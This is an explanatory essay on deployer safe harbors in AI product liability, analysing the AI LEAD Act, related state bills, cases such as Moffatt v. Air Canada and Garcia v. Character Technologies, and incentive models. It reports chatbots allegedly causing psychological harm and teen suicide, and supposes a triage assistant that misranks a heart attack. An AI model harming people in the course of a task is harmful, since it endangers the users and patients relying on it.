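# Deployer safe harbors and the safety incentives of foundation model developers

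## AI supply chains and the basics of liability

A deployer safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a business from liability when an AI model it uses causes harm, provided the business followed the terms that the model's developer documented. The business, called the deployer, uses the model in its own product, service or decisions. The developer is the company that trained the model and supplies it to others. If the law protects the deployer, an injured person has to seek compensation from the developer. The rule is meant to encourage developers to build safer models because they expect to pay for accidents. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, would create such a rule.

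The rule matters most for foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as large language models, that many different products use. A flaw in one of them can appear in thousands of products at once, and the people it affects usually have no dealings with the company that trained the model.

### Who can see and who can reduce the risks

Few businesses build every part of the AI products they offer. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains the language model, the app's maker adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data.

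Consider a simpler relative of that app. A developer trains a foundation model. A software company adapts it into an assistant that reads what patients write about their symptoms and ranks them by urgency, a task that clinicians call triage. One hundred clinics run the assistant. At one of them a patient mistakes the early signs of a heart attack for indigestion and describes them that way, the assistant ranks the message as routine, and nobody reads it until the next day. (Often there is no software company in the middle, and the clinic builds directly on the developer's model.)

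The developer knows what went into the model and how it behaved in testing. But a modern model is a vast array of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the developer finds flaws largely by trying the model out. It also doesn't know that one clinic serves mostly elderly patients, or that another has no nurse on duty at night. However, only the developer can change the model's general behavior, such as a tendency to reassure worried people, and one correction reaches all 100 clinics.

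The software company knows more about triage than the model's developer does, but less about the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual division of labor in fine-tuning (further training on specialized data), in which the upstream provider contributes the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm contributes data and expertise from its field. The software company can therefore test the assistant on real triage records and set the point at which it passes a patient to a nurse. But Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company adapting a model can unintentionally weaken its safety features. The company may then miss the problem because it lacks access to the underlying model or information about it. The developer cannot foresee every adaptation.

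The clinic sees patients and outcomes, so it will probably be the first to learn that the assistant ranked a heart attack as routine. It decides whether a nurse checks each ranking, which patients may use the assistant, and whether to use it at all, but it cannot retrain the model. If the developer releases an update, the assistant may behave differently the next morning, and the clinic may be unable to restore the old behavior. Hopkins and colleagues use the term "dispersed control" for an upstream change that no downstream adjustment can reverse. The patient knows their own symptoms but may not even know that software ranked them.

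*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the business that answers for an AI system may not know its dangers. Other firms in the supply chain may withhold what they know, probably to protect trade secrets. They may not realize that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' contributions interact and appear only in use. Suppose an update changes how the model reads medical abbreviations, the software company tuned the assistant to the old reading, and nurses at one clinic add notes full of abbreviations. Together, these actions could create a risk that none of them would create alone.

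Finding the cause afterwards is hard too. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily trace a problem in the finished system back to the ingredient that caused it. They also show, in theory and experiment, that explanations of an AI system's output become less faithful as the supply chain grows longer and wider. A clinic that asks why the assistant ranked a patient low may therefore get a wrong answer.

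One sensible response is to match tasks to abilities. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guide, assigns developers the tasks for which they have enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. The developer would therefore test for general failures, and the clinic would monitor its own patients. Because the guide is voluntary, it cannot make anyone pay for neglecting these tasks, but liability can.

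### Negligence, strict liability, design defect and failure to warn

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The patient could sue the clinic for leaving the rankings unread overnight, and could also sue the developer if it marketed the model to clinics without testing it on medical questions. Ramakrishnan concludes that in the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury, as opposed to breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers.

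Under strict liability, a supplier can be liable even if it was careful. In a product case, the patient would have to show that the assistant was a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The clinic is an unlikely target for such a claim because it provides medical care, which is a service. *AI as a Product*, from the UIC Law Library, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, does not count services as products. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product.

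A product has a design defect when its design makes it unreasonably unsafe. Suppose the assistant ranks every message, even one that leaves out the patient's age or how long the pain has lasted. If the software company could, at little cost, have made it ask for the missing information or hand the message to a nurse, the patient has a fair argument that the design is defective.

Failure to warn means liability for inadequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. The developer's tests might have shown that the model underrates symptoms that patients describe in poor English. If the documentation omits this, the patient can argue that the clinic would have had a nurse read those messages if it had known. The clinic should also tell patients that software does the first sorting of their messages.

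Scholars disagree about how far to go beyond negligence. The law professor John McGinnis, whom JURIST quotes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability would discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injury but not the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan shares part of that worry, but he objects that negligence requires the injured person to prove what the developer did wrong. Gathering that proof costs money, which lowers the value of a settlement and may deter some people from suing. He proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a plain malfunction, without further evidence. This would make a large difference to the clinic's patient, who could easily produce the ranking in court but not the developer's testing records.

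### Who has had to answer so far

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the deployer had to pay. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could fly first and request the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to another page of the site, which ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate.

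The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for the whole website. California has since enacted a statute that bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defense. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling carries limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind the courts. It does show how a claim ordinarily proceeds, with the customer suing the company they dealt with. No chatbot supplier was a party, and the tribunal did not need to ask who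 had built the chatbot.

Claims against AI developers have needed more legal groundwork. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, as well as its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with the app's fictional characters. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn.

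The defendants had argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. On whether the app was a product, she distinguished its content from its design. Courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, but Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from design defects like these. By the same reasoning, the clinic's patient would do better to challenge the assistant's tendency to rank incomplete messages than the wording of one reply.

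Google is the closest thing to an upstream supplier in the case. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services, which Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. Alleging that Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. The judge also contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which a company had designed car seats with a carmaker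 but had not substantially participated in integrating them. A developer that sells every clinic the same access to the same model is probably more like the seat maker, although it would still be liable for harm caused by a defect in the model itself.

The judge ruled on the motion to dismiss before seeing any evidence and had to take Garcia's allegations as true, and no jury ever weighed them. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, JURIST reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement "in principle" covered several similar suits. *Garcia* therefore established little more than that a product claim against an AI company can survive a motion to dismiss.

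Other cases have taken its place. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm, the National Law Review reported. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The courts had still not settled whether OpenAI was legally responsible by 1 December 2026, when the radio station KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. In these suits, as in the claims against Character Technologies, the company that trained the model also ran the service, so they will give little guidance on how to divide a loss between a developer and a separate business such as a clinic.

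### Four forms of protection

"Safe harbor" can mean any of four legal devices, and the choice among them matters a great deal to both sides. For example, a clinic might follow every documented term for its AI assistant, yet its manager might do nothing after the receptionist reports twice that the assistant is ranking chest pain too low. The terms do not require the clinic to report such problems.

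Immunity removes the claim altogether. The patient recovers nothing from the clinic, whatever the manager knew.

Early dismissal lets the clinic leave the suit near its start by showing that it kept to the terms, while the case against the developer continues. This saves the clinic most of its legal costs. The receptionist's reports would probably never surface, because the parties exchange most documents later in a case, after the clinic would have left.

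An affirmative defense is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. The clinic stays in the suit, hands over its records and pays its lawyers, and it wins if it proves that it met the conditions. The reports come to light but do not change the result, because the conditions do not mention them. A defendant that does not meet the burden of proof loses the defense. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced the relevant part, and the tribunal held that it had not proven a contractual defense.

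Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a clinic that followed the terms took reasonable care, but the patient can overturn that assumption with evidence. Two ignored reports about chest pain are good evidence, so this patient could well win.

### The economist's test of care

Economists who study accidents judge a liability rule by whether it makes the party that could prevent a harm pay for it. They reason that a party takes efficient care only if it bears the cost of the harm that care would prevent.

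Let x be what a party spends on care, H the size of the harm in money, and p(x) the probability of the harm, which falls as x rises. The total cost to everyone, x + p(x)H, is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A party that expects to pay only a share s of the harm minimizes x + s·p(x)H instead, so it stops spending once another dollar prevents less than 1/s dollars of expected harm. For example, a developer that expects to pay a quarter of the damage will skip any safety measure that prevents less than four dollars of expected harm per dollar spent. At s = 0, liability gives it no reason to spend anything, though it may still care about its reputation, its customers or the patients.

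A party's incentive to take care depends on what it would pay if it were careless. Under a negligence rule, a careful clinic pays nothing, but it still has a reason to be careful because it would bear the loss if it fell short. This works only if courts can tell careful conduct from careless conduct, which is easier for a clinic's staffing than for a developer's training methods.

In a supply chain, both the developer and the clinic can reduce the chance that the heart attack goes unnoticed, but the damages for one injury add up to only 100 percent of the loss. Any fixed split leaves at least one of them paying less than the whole loss, and so with too little reason to take care. A fault-based rule can avoid this problem because a careless clinic bears the entire loss if the developer has taken enough care, and vice versa.

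Care also includes looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A clinic has a similar disincentive, because a written record of the assistant's errors helps prevent new ones but could hurt its defense in court.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the cost of harm. It is the obvious objection to protecting deployers, since a clinic that cannot lose a lawsuit may stop paying a nurse to check the rankings. Without any protection, the same problem can arise with developers, because liability gives them little reason to make a model safer if their customers pay for every accident. How much care a protected clinic would give up depends partly on the form of protection. Under immunity it could ignore its receptionist's reports without legal consequences, but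 under a rebuttable presumption those reports could still cause it to lose the case.

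## How a deployer safe harbor works: the AI LEAD Act

A shop that sells a ladder with a bad weld can be liable for the customer's fall, even if nobody at the shop could have spotted the flaw. American product liability law generally lets an injured person sue distributors and suppliers as well as the manufacturer, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). This gives the customer someone nearby to sue, and the shop can try to recover any damages it pays from the manufacturer.

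Many states have softened the rule with innocent-seller laws, which generally release a retailer that passed the goods on unchanged and did not know of the defect, provided the customer can still collect from the manufacturer. In Illinois, for example, a retailer that names the manufacturer can leave the strict-liability part of the case once the manufacturer has answered the complaint. The retailer has to stay if it knew of the defect, helped to create it, or had significant control over the design or the warnings. The court can bring the retailer back if the manufacturer proves unable to pay.

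The AI LEAD Act would extend a similar idea to businesses that use AI, but the analogy is loose. The shop has few chances to prevent a fall once it hands over the ladder, whereas a clinic oversees its triage assistant every day. Releasing the clinic from liability could therefore reduce safety more than releasing the shop.

### The clinic's way out of the lawsuit

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. The bill, which is not law, would class AI systems as products and let injured people, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue developers and deployers in federal court. Its definition of an AI system covers most software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the triage assistant would qualify.

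Suppose that a clinic licenses the assistant directly from the company that trained the model. The assistant ranks a patient's heart attack as routine, and the patient sues both the clinic and the developer. Section 101 gives the patient four possible grounds against the developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, for which the developer is strictly liable. To prove careless design, the patient normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. However, the court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence cases.

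Section 102 makes the clinic liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The misuse must be contrary to the intended use and be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. Using the product as the developer intended therefore doesn't make the clinic liable as a developer. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and the way it distributed the product. A company that advertises its assistant to clinics could hardly argue that triage was not an intended use, even if its documentation never mentioned triage.

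Section 102 therefore protects a clinic even if it ignores much of the documentation, as long as it does not intentionally misuse or substantially modify the product. This is more generous than a rule that protects only businesses that follow the developer's terms.

Section 302 provides the safe harbor through early dismissal. The court "shall dismiss" the clinic from the case at its request if the developer is a party, the court has jurisdiction over the developer, the developer can pay any likely judgment, and the clinic is not liable under section 102.

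It is unclear how early the clinic could leave the suit. Whether it modified or misused the assistant is a question of fact, and the bill has no rule on who must prove it or when. As in *Garcia*, the court would at first have to take the patient's allegations as true, so a plausible claim that the manager knowingly misused the assistant might keep the clinic in the suit until the parties have exchanged documents. The developer's finances could also delay the clinic's exit, since the court has to estimate the damages before it can decide whether a start-up could pay them.

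If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the clinic may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, regardless of the clinic's own conduct. It can then seek indemnification from the developer, including its legal costs, though that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. If the clinic and the developer were both at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect the whole sum from either defendant, so a court would have to decide whether each is liable for only its own portion or for the full amount.

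If the software company is put back between the model's developer and the clinic, the bill treats both companies as developers, because the software company designs and codes the assistant. Section 302 refers only to "the developer", so the clinic can probably leave the case once the software company is in court and able to pay, even if nobody has sued the model's developer. The patient may see little reason to sue a second, better-funded company. In that case only the software company is held liable, and the company that could fix the model for all 100 clinics pays nothing.

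### Three clinics

An example with three clinics that use the same assistant makes the wording easier to judge. According to the documentation, a nurse at each clinic should read every low-ranked message within an hour. The developer is in court and has plenty of money.

At the careful clinic, a nurse reads the message in time and agrees with the ranking because the patient's description sounds like indigestion. The court dismisses the clinic from the suit. The patient continues the suit against the developer, arguing that the assistant should have asked about age and other symptoms before ranking anything. The safe harbor works well here because the clinic did its part and only the developer could have changed how the assistant handles vague messages.

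At the careless clinic, the manager never opened the documentation, and messages that arrive at night wait until morning. The clinic broke an instruction unintentionally, so section 102 does not seem to apply. Leaving out the nurse may not count as misuse either, because the developer intended the assistant to rank patients' messages. The misuse clause mentions only the intended use, whereas the definition of substantial modification also mentions the "manner of use". Even a manager who read the instruction and then cut the night nurse to save money could argue that this was not misuse. On the most natural reading, the careless clinic avoids liability in the federal case.

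The developer is then the only defendant left. Strict liability under the bill covers products that are unreasonably dangerous in reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and a developer can easily foresee that some clinics will not read the instructions. The developer might therefore pay for an injury that one nurse could have prevented. This could improve safety if the developer responds by adding an alarm for unread messages. Alternatively, the jury might decide that the missing nurse, not the assistant, caused the harm, and the patient would get nothing from the federal suit. The bill has no provision for assigning a share of the blame to a clinic that has already left the case.

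The fine-tuning clinic has the developer's permission to train the assistant further on the clinic's own records. Those records contain many stomach complaints and few heart attacks, so the fine-tuned assistant ranks chest pain lower than before. Because the developer authorized the fine-tuning, it is not a substantial modification, and the clinic leaves the case even though its own change caused the damage. The clinic probably didn't notice the damage, as Williams and colleagues warned could happen.

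The patient's claim against the developer is also weak, because the assistant ranked chest pain properly when the clinic received it. For a strict-liability or design claim, the defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (Barnes & Thornburg, National Law Review, 2025) predicts that this will be difficult to establish for systems that keep learning. The patient's best argument may be that the developer was careless to offer fine-tuning without a safety check afterwards, or without a warning about unbalanced records.

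The fine-tuning clinic might also be liable as a developer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs" an AI system, including for its own commercial use, and its definition of "design" covers fine-tuning. On that reading, the permission does not help the clinic. Courts might reject this argument because it would leave the definition of substantial modification with little effect. But a cautious clinic would probably have to assume that fine-tuning puts its protection at risk.

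### Whether a state negligence claim survives

The careless clinic may still be held liable in state court for the missing nurse. The court dismisses a deployer from a "liability action", which section 3 limits to a civil action brought under section 301, the bill's own federal right to sue. A patient's suit against the clinic for ordinary negligence under state law is not such an action.

Section 304, on preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), supports the same conclusion. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or adopt stronger protections. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* treats the bill as a minimum level of protection. The bill's ban on certain contract terms also covers limits on liability under "applicable State law", so the drafters evidently expected state claims to continue.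 The clause protecting a deployer that merely licenses or uses an AI system concerns only violations of section 101, which sets out the developer's duties, so it does not cover the clinic's own duty to read rankings promptly.

A clinic could reply that the state claim conflicts with the purpose of the safe harbor, since Congress probably would not protect deployers from suits in one court and leave them exposed in another. The bill's findings give this some support because they describe unpredictable allocation of liability as a problem. The argument would still be hard to win, because a section of the bill expressly allows stronger state protections.

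The clinic has another reply if the patient brings the negligence claim and the federal claims in one lawsuit. Because a liability action may rest on "any theory", the clinic could argue that the court must dismiss the clinic from the whole suit. The patient can avoid this by suing the clinic separately in state court, but must then pay for two lawsuits, and the defendant in each can blame the absent party.

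If the negligence claim survives, as seems likely, the safe harbor protects the clinic only from the federal lawsuit that the same bill would create. The clinic probably faces no product claims today because it is a service provider, so it would gain little from the bill, and it would take on the new risk of being held liable in place of a developer that cannot pay. The developer would face new federal claims. The careless clinic would still have a reason to hire the nurse, so the moral hazard would be smaller than section 302 suggests on its own.

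### Contract terms that undo the rule

A developer that expects to pay for accidents could try to shift the cost back to the clinic through their contract. Section 201 would make some of these terms unenforceable. A developer could not include language that waives a deployer's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from the product. Similar limits would apply to the terms that developers and deployers give to users.

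Suppose the clinic pays $20,000 a year for the assistant, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the clinic is held liable in place of a foreign developer and pays a patient $2 million, the cap would let it recover only one percent of that from the developer. A court would probably find that unreasonable, but the bill does not define the word. A hospital chain that negotiated a lower price in return for a higher cap might have made a fair bargain.

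An indemnity from the clinic to the developer is harder to deal with. The developer could leave the patient's rights alone and have the clinic promise to reimburse whatever the developer has to pay. Section 201 does not mention such promises. The clinic could argue that the promise effectively limits the developer's liability to zero, and the developer could answer that it still owes the patient the full amount. If courts accepted the developer's answer, a standard clause could send the whole cost back to the clinic, even after the court had dismissed it from the suit.

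### The bills in Maryland, Illinois and Vermont

Legislators in three states introduced bills in 2026 that share much of their wording with one another and some of it with the AI LEAD Act: Maryland's *Civil Actions* (HB 712), Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (SB 3590), and Vermont's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (H.792).

| | AI LEAD Act | Maryland HB 712 | Illinois SB 3590 | Vermont H.792 |
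|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that makes a deployer liable | Intentional, contrary to the intended use | Intentional, contrary to an express warranty | Same as Maryland | Same as Maryland |
| Protection for the deployer | Dismissal from the case | Presumption that the product is not defective | Same presumption; damages reduced by the developer's share | Same as Illinois |
| Deployer stands in for an insolvent developer | Yes | No | No | No |
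| Strict liability for developers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Other state-law claims | Survive unless they conflict | Survive | Survive unless they directly conflict | Survive |

The careless clinic would be even safer from the misuse clause under the state bills, because a developer that promises nothing about night-time use gives the clinic no warranty to contradict. The fine-tuning clinic would have less protection. Under the bills, a deployer is liable if it makes a "material and substantial change" to the product, but the bills do not define the phrase or expressly exempt changes that the developer authorized. The clinic would have to argue that fine-tuning was one of the uses the developer intended.

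None of the three bills lets the clinic leave the lawsuit early. They give it a rebuttable presumption that the product is not defective if it has a risk management policy that follows industry best practices and suits its size and its use of the system. Maryland's bill also requires the clinic to have adhered to the policy, while the Illinois and Vermont bills require only that it "designed and implemented" one. The careless clinic could perhaps meet that test with a good policy that it stopped following after a month. The presumption is also an odd fit, because a clinic's policy is very weak evidence of whether the developer's software is defective.

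Many clinics would fall outside these bills because a business does not count as a deployer if it has fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users of its product. Meeting either condition is enough, so a hospital with 2,000 staff and 9,000 patients using the assistant would also be exempt. Ordinary state law would continue to govern all of these providers.

The drafting is rough in places. In Illinois, the presumption applies "if and only if" the deployer has met a long list of conditions on testing and training data, and also "if and only if" it has a risk management policy. Vermont's bill applies the long list to the developer, which is surely what the Illinois drafters meant. All three bills would also require the injured person to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable unintended uses, which looks like the opposite of what the drafters intended.

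### Arguments for and against

The sponsors argue that the bill would give AI companies an incentive to make safer products. Durbin said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that it "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car, whose maker a parent can sue. The committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that companies would remain free to decide how to make their systems safe. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that injured consumers currently have no clear way to hold companies accountable. The bill's other supporters include trial lawyers, parents' groups and one AI company, Bria AI.

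These arguments support suing developers but do not explain why deployers deserve protection. The finding that unpredictable liability endangers businesses, particularly small ones, comes closest to giving a reason. That is a fair concern for a clinic with a dozen staff, but the AI LEAD Act's protection does not depend on size, so a national hospital chain would also receive it.

Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers report complaints that the bill would stifle innovation and that its standards are too vague. They also object that it would apply retroactively, covering any suit filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. This objection has some merit on incentives as well as fairness, because a new rule cannot change past behavior.

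Disagreement about deployers was sharper at Maryland's hearing on HB 712 on 25 February 2026. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 712* (2026) warned that hospitals using diagnostic tools could face more litigation even when they act responsibly. The bill's text supports this only in part, because a hospital could not be liable merely for using a product but would have no quick way to end a lawsuit if sued. TechNet (2026), a group of technology executives, objected that many AI applications have no established best practices, so nobody can tell who qualifies for the presumption. A clinic writing its policy would face the same problem.

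The state's trial lawyers supported the bill but wanted to remove the presumption. In the Maryland Association for Justice's *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), they argued that the presumption would reward compliance with best practices even if the product still hurts people. This concern about box-ticking is reasonable, but they probably overstated the legal effect, because HB 712 requires the injured person to prove the developer's lack of care with or without the presumption.

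### Where the bills stand

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker, showed no votes on it as of late August 2026. The only visible progress has been new cosponsors, including Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, who both joined in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt.

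The state bills fared no better. Maryland's HB 712 had a committee hearing but was not amended. In June, after the legislature's session had ended, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed it as introduced. In April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3590* still listed the bill's 18 February referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media panel as its last action. It is unclear whether Vermont's H.792 got beyond its introduction.

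Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 3590, had more success with SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed. SB 315 sets safety and transparency requirements for the largest AI developers and takes effect in January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027*, so an injured patient could not sue under it.

Newer federal proposals have been less generous to deployers. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would make developers and deployers share liability (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). Hawley himself has joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should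 be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, October 2026). Also in October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate Democrats are now debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

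## How liability and prices affect the developer's spending on safety

The AI LEAD Act's sponsors expect developers to spend more on safety once injured people can sue them, but a developer may have a reason to spend even if the law holds only its customers liable. A clinic that pays for accidents should be willing to pay more for an AI assistant that causes fewer of them, so the developer can recover the cost of a fix through its fees. The effect of a safe harbor therefore depends on how much of that cost the developer already recovers this way.

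### One fix or one hundred nurses

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 100 clinics faces a 4 percent chance per year that the triage assistant contributes to a harm of $1 million. The developer can spend $500,000 a year to improve how the assistant handles vague messages, which cuts the chance by 2 percentage points at every clinic. Each clinic can also spend $10,000 a year to have a nurse review low-ranked messages, which cuts its own chance by 1.5 points.

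| | Spending on safety | Chance of harm at each clinic | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Review only | $1.0m | 2.5% | $2.5m | $3.5m |
| Fix only | $0.5m | 2% | $2.0m | $2.5m |
| Both | $1.5m | 0.5% | $0.5m | $2.0m |

Doing both is cheapest overall. A dollar spent on the fix prevents $4 of expected harm, compared with $1.50 for a dollar spent on nurses, because the fix reaches every clinic at once. In the table, the nurses and the fix are assumed to catch different mistakes. If they mostly caught the same ones, doing both would be worth less.

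Now suppose that the clinics are liable for all of the harm and the developer is immune. The fix spares each clinic $20,000 a year in expected damages, or $2 million in total, and the developer needs to collect a quarter of that, $500,000, to cover its costs. If it can charge each clinic $8,000 more for the improved assistant, the fix brings in $800,000 and the developer makes it even without the threat of a lawsuit. If it can charge only $3,000 more, the fix brings in $300,000 and the immune developer leaves the assistant as it is.

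Under a safe harbor that moves all of the liability to the developer, the fix would save the developer up to $2 million in damages, so it would make the fix even if clinics would not pay more for it. A safe harbor can therefore change the developer's decision only if, without one, the developer's fees would capture less than a quarter of the fix's value. Above that share, the developer would make the fix even without the safe harbor.

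### How bargaining can cancel a liability rule

The idea that bargaining can make a liability rule irrelevant goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbor's crops, which sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year, and three steers destroy six. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. The third steer costs him the same either way, so he ends up with the same herd, and the law affects only which neighbor is richer. This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing.

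The same thing can happen when a business sells a product. An article on the legal website FindLaw defines a product's "full price" as p + s + r(s)L, where p is the cost of making one unit, s is the safety spending on it, r(s) is the risk of injury, which falls as s rises, and L is the loss if an injury happens. In the article, the injured person is the buyer. When the buyer is a clinic, L is the compensation that someone owes the patient.

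Suppose the assistant costs the developer $30,000 per clinic to run, rivals compete the price down to cost, and no clinic has a nurse reviewing messages. If the clinics are liable, each pays $30,000 for the unimproved assistant and expects $40,000 in damages, for a full price of $70,000. With the fix, a clinic pays $35,000 and expects $20,000 in damages, for a full price of $55,000. If the developer is liable, it adds the expected damages to its fee, and the clinic pays $70,000 without the fix or $55,000 with it. Under both rules, a developer that makes the fix can offer a full price $15,000 lower than a rival that doesn't. Recovering the cost of liability through the price is called pass-through. The AI LEAD Act's ban on certain contract terms would not limit what a developer charges.

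Patients complicate the analysis because they are not party to the sale. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products that harm people other than the buyer, such as a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbor's eye or a gun that a criminal uses to commit murder. In their model, manufacturers in a competitive market choose how much to spend on safety, x, and buyers choose how much care to take, y. If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, making them alone liable produces the best outcome. Buyers take proper care and demand safe products. They also buy the right amount, because the price plus their expected liability reflects the product's full cost to society.

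In a more general result in Hay and Spier's appendix, competition leads manufacturers to choose the safety spending x that minimizes x + y + π(x, y)(C + M), where y is the buyer's spending on care, π(x, y) is the probability of harm, C is what the buyer would owe and M is what the manufacturer would owe. Only the sum C + M appears in the formula, so moving liability from the buyer to the manufacturer affects the manufacturer's incentive only through y, which the buyer chooses by considering C alone. Under these assumptions, a safe harbor for clinics would give the developer no additional reason to pay for the fix, and it would weaken each clinic's reason to pay for a nurse.

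### What clinics would need to know and be able to pay

Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it, which is probably the hardest assumption to defend for a foundation model. At a 4 percent yearly risk, a clinic can expect one serious harm in 25 years, and with the fix it can expect one in 50 years. No clinic could tell from its own records whether the developer had made the fix. The developer might be able to tell, because it could expect to hear of two harms a year across all its customers instead of four, though that difference could be luck in any single year.

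If clinics can't see the fix, they won't pay extra for it, and an immune developer can save $500,000 by skipping it. A liable developer avoids $2 million in expected damages by making the fix, whether or not any clinic notices. A safe harbor is therefore most likely to improve the model when clinics can't easily see how safe it is. Independent testing could also help by letting clinics compare products, although a test would need to detect a difference of two percentage points in the rate of a rare event.

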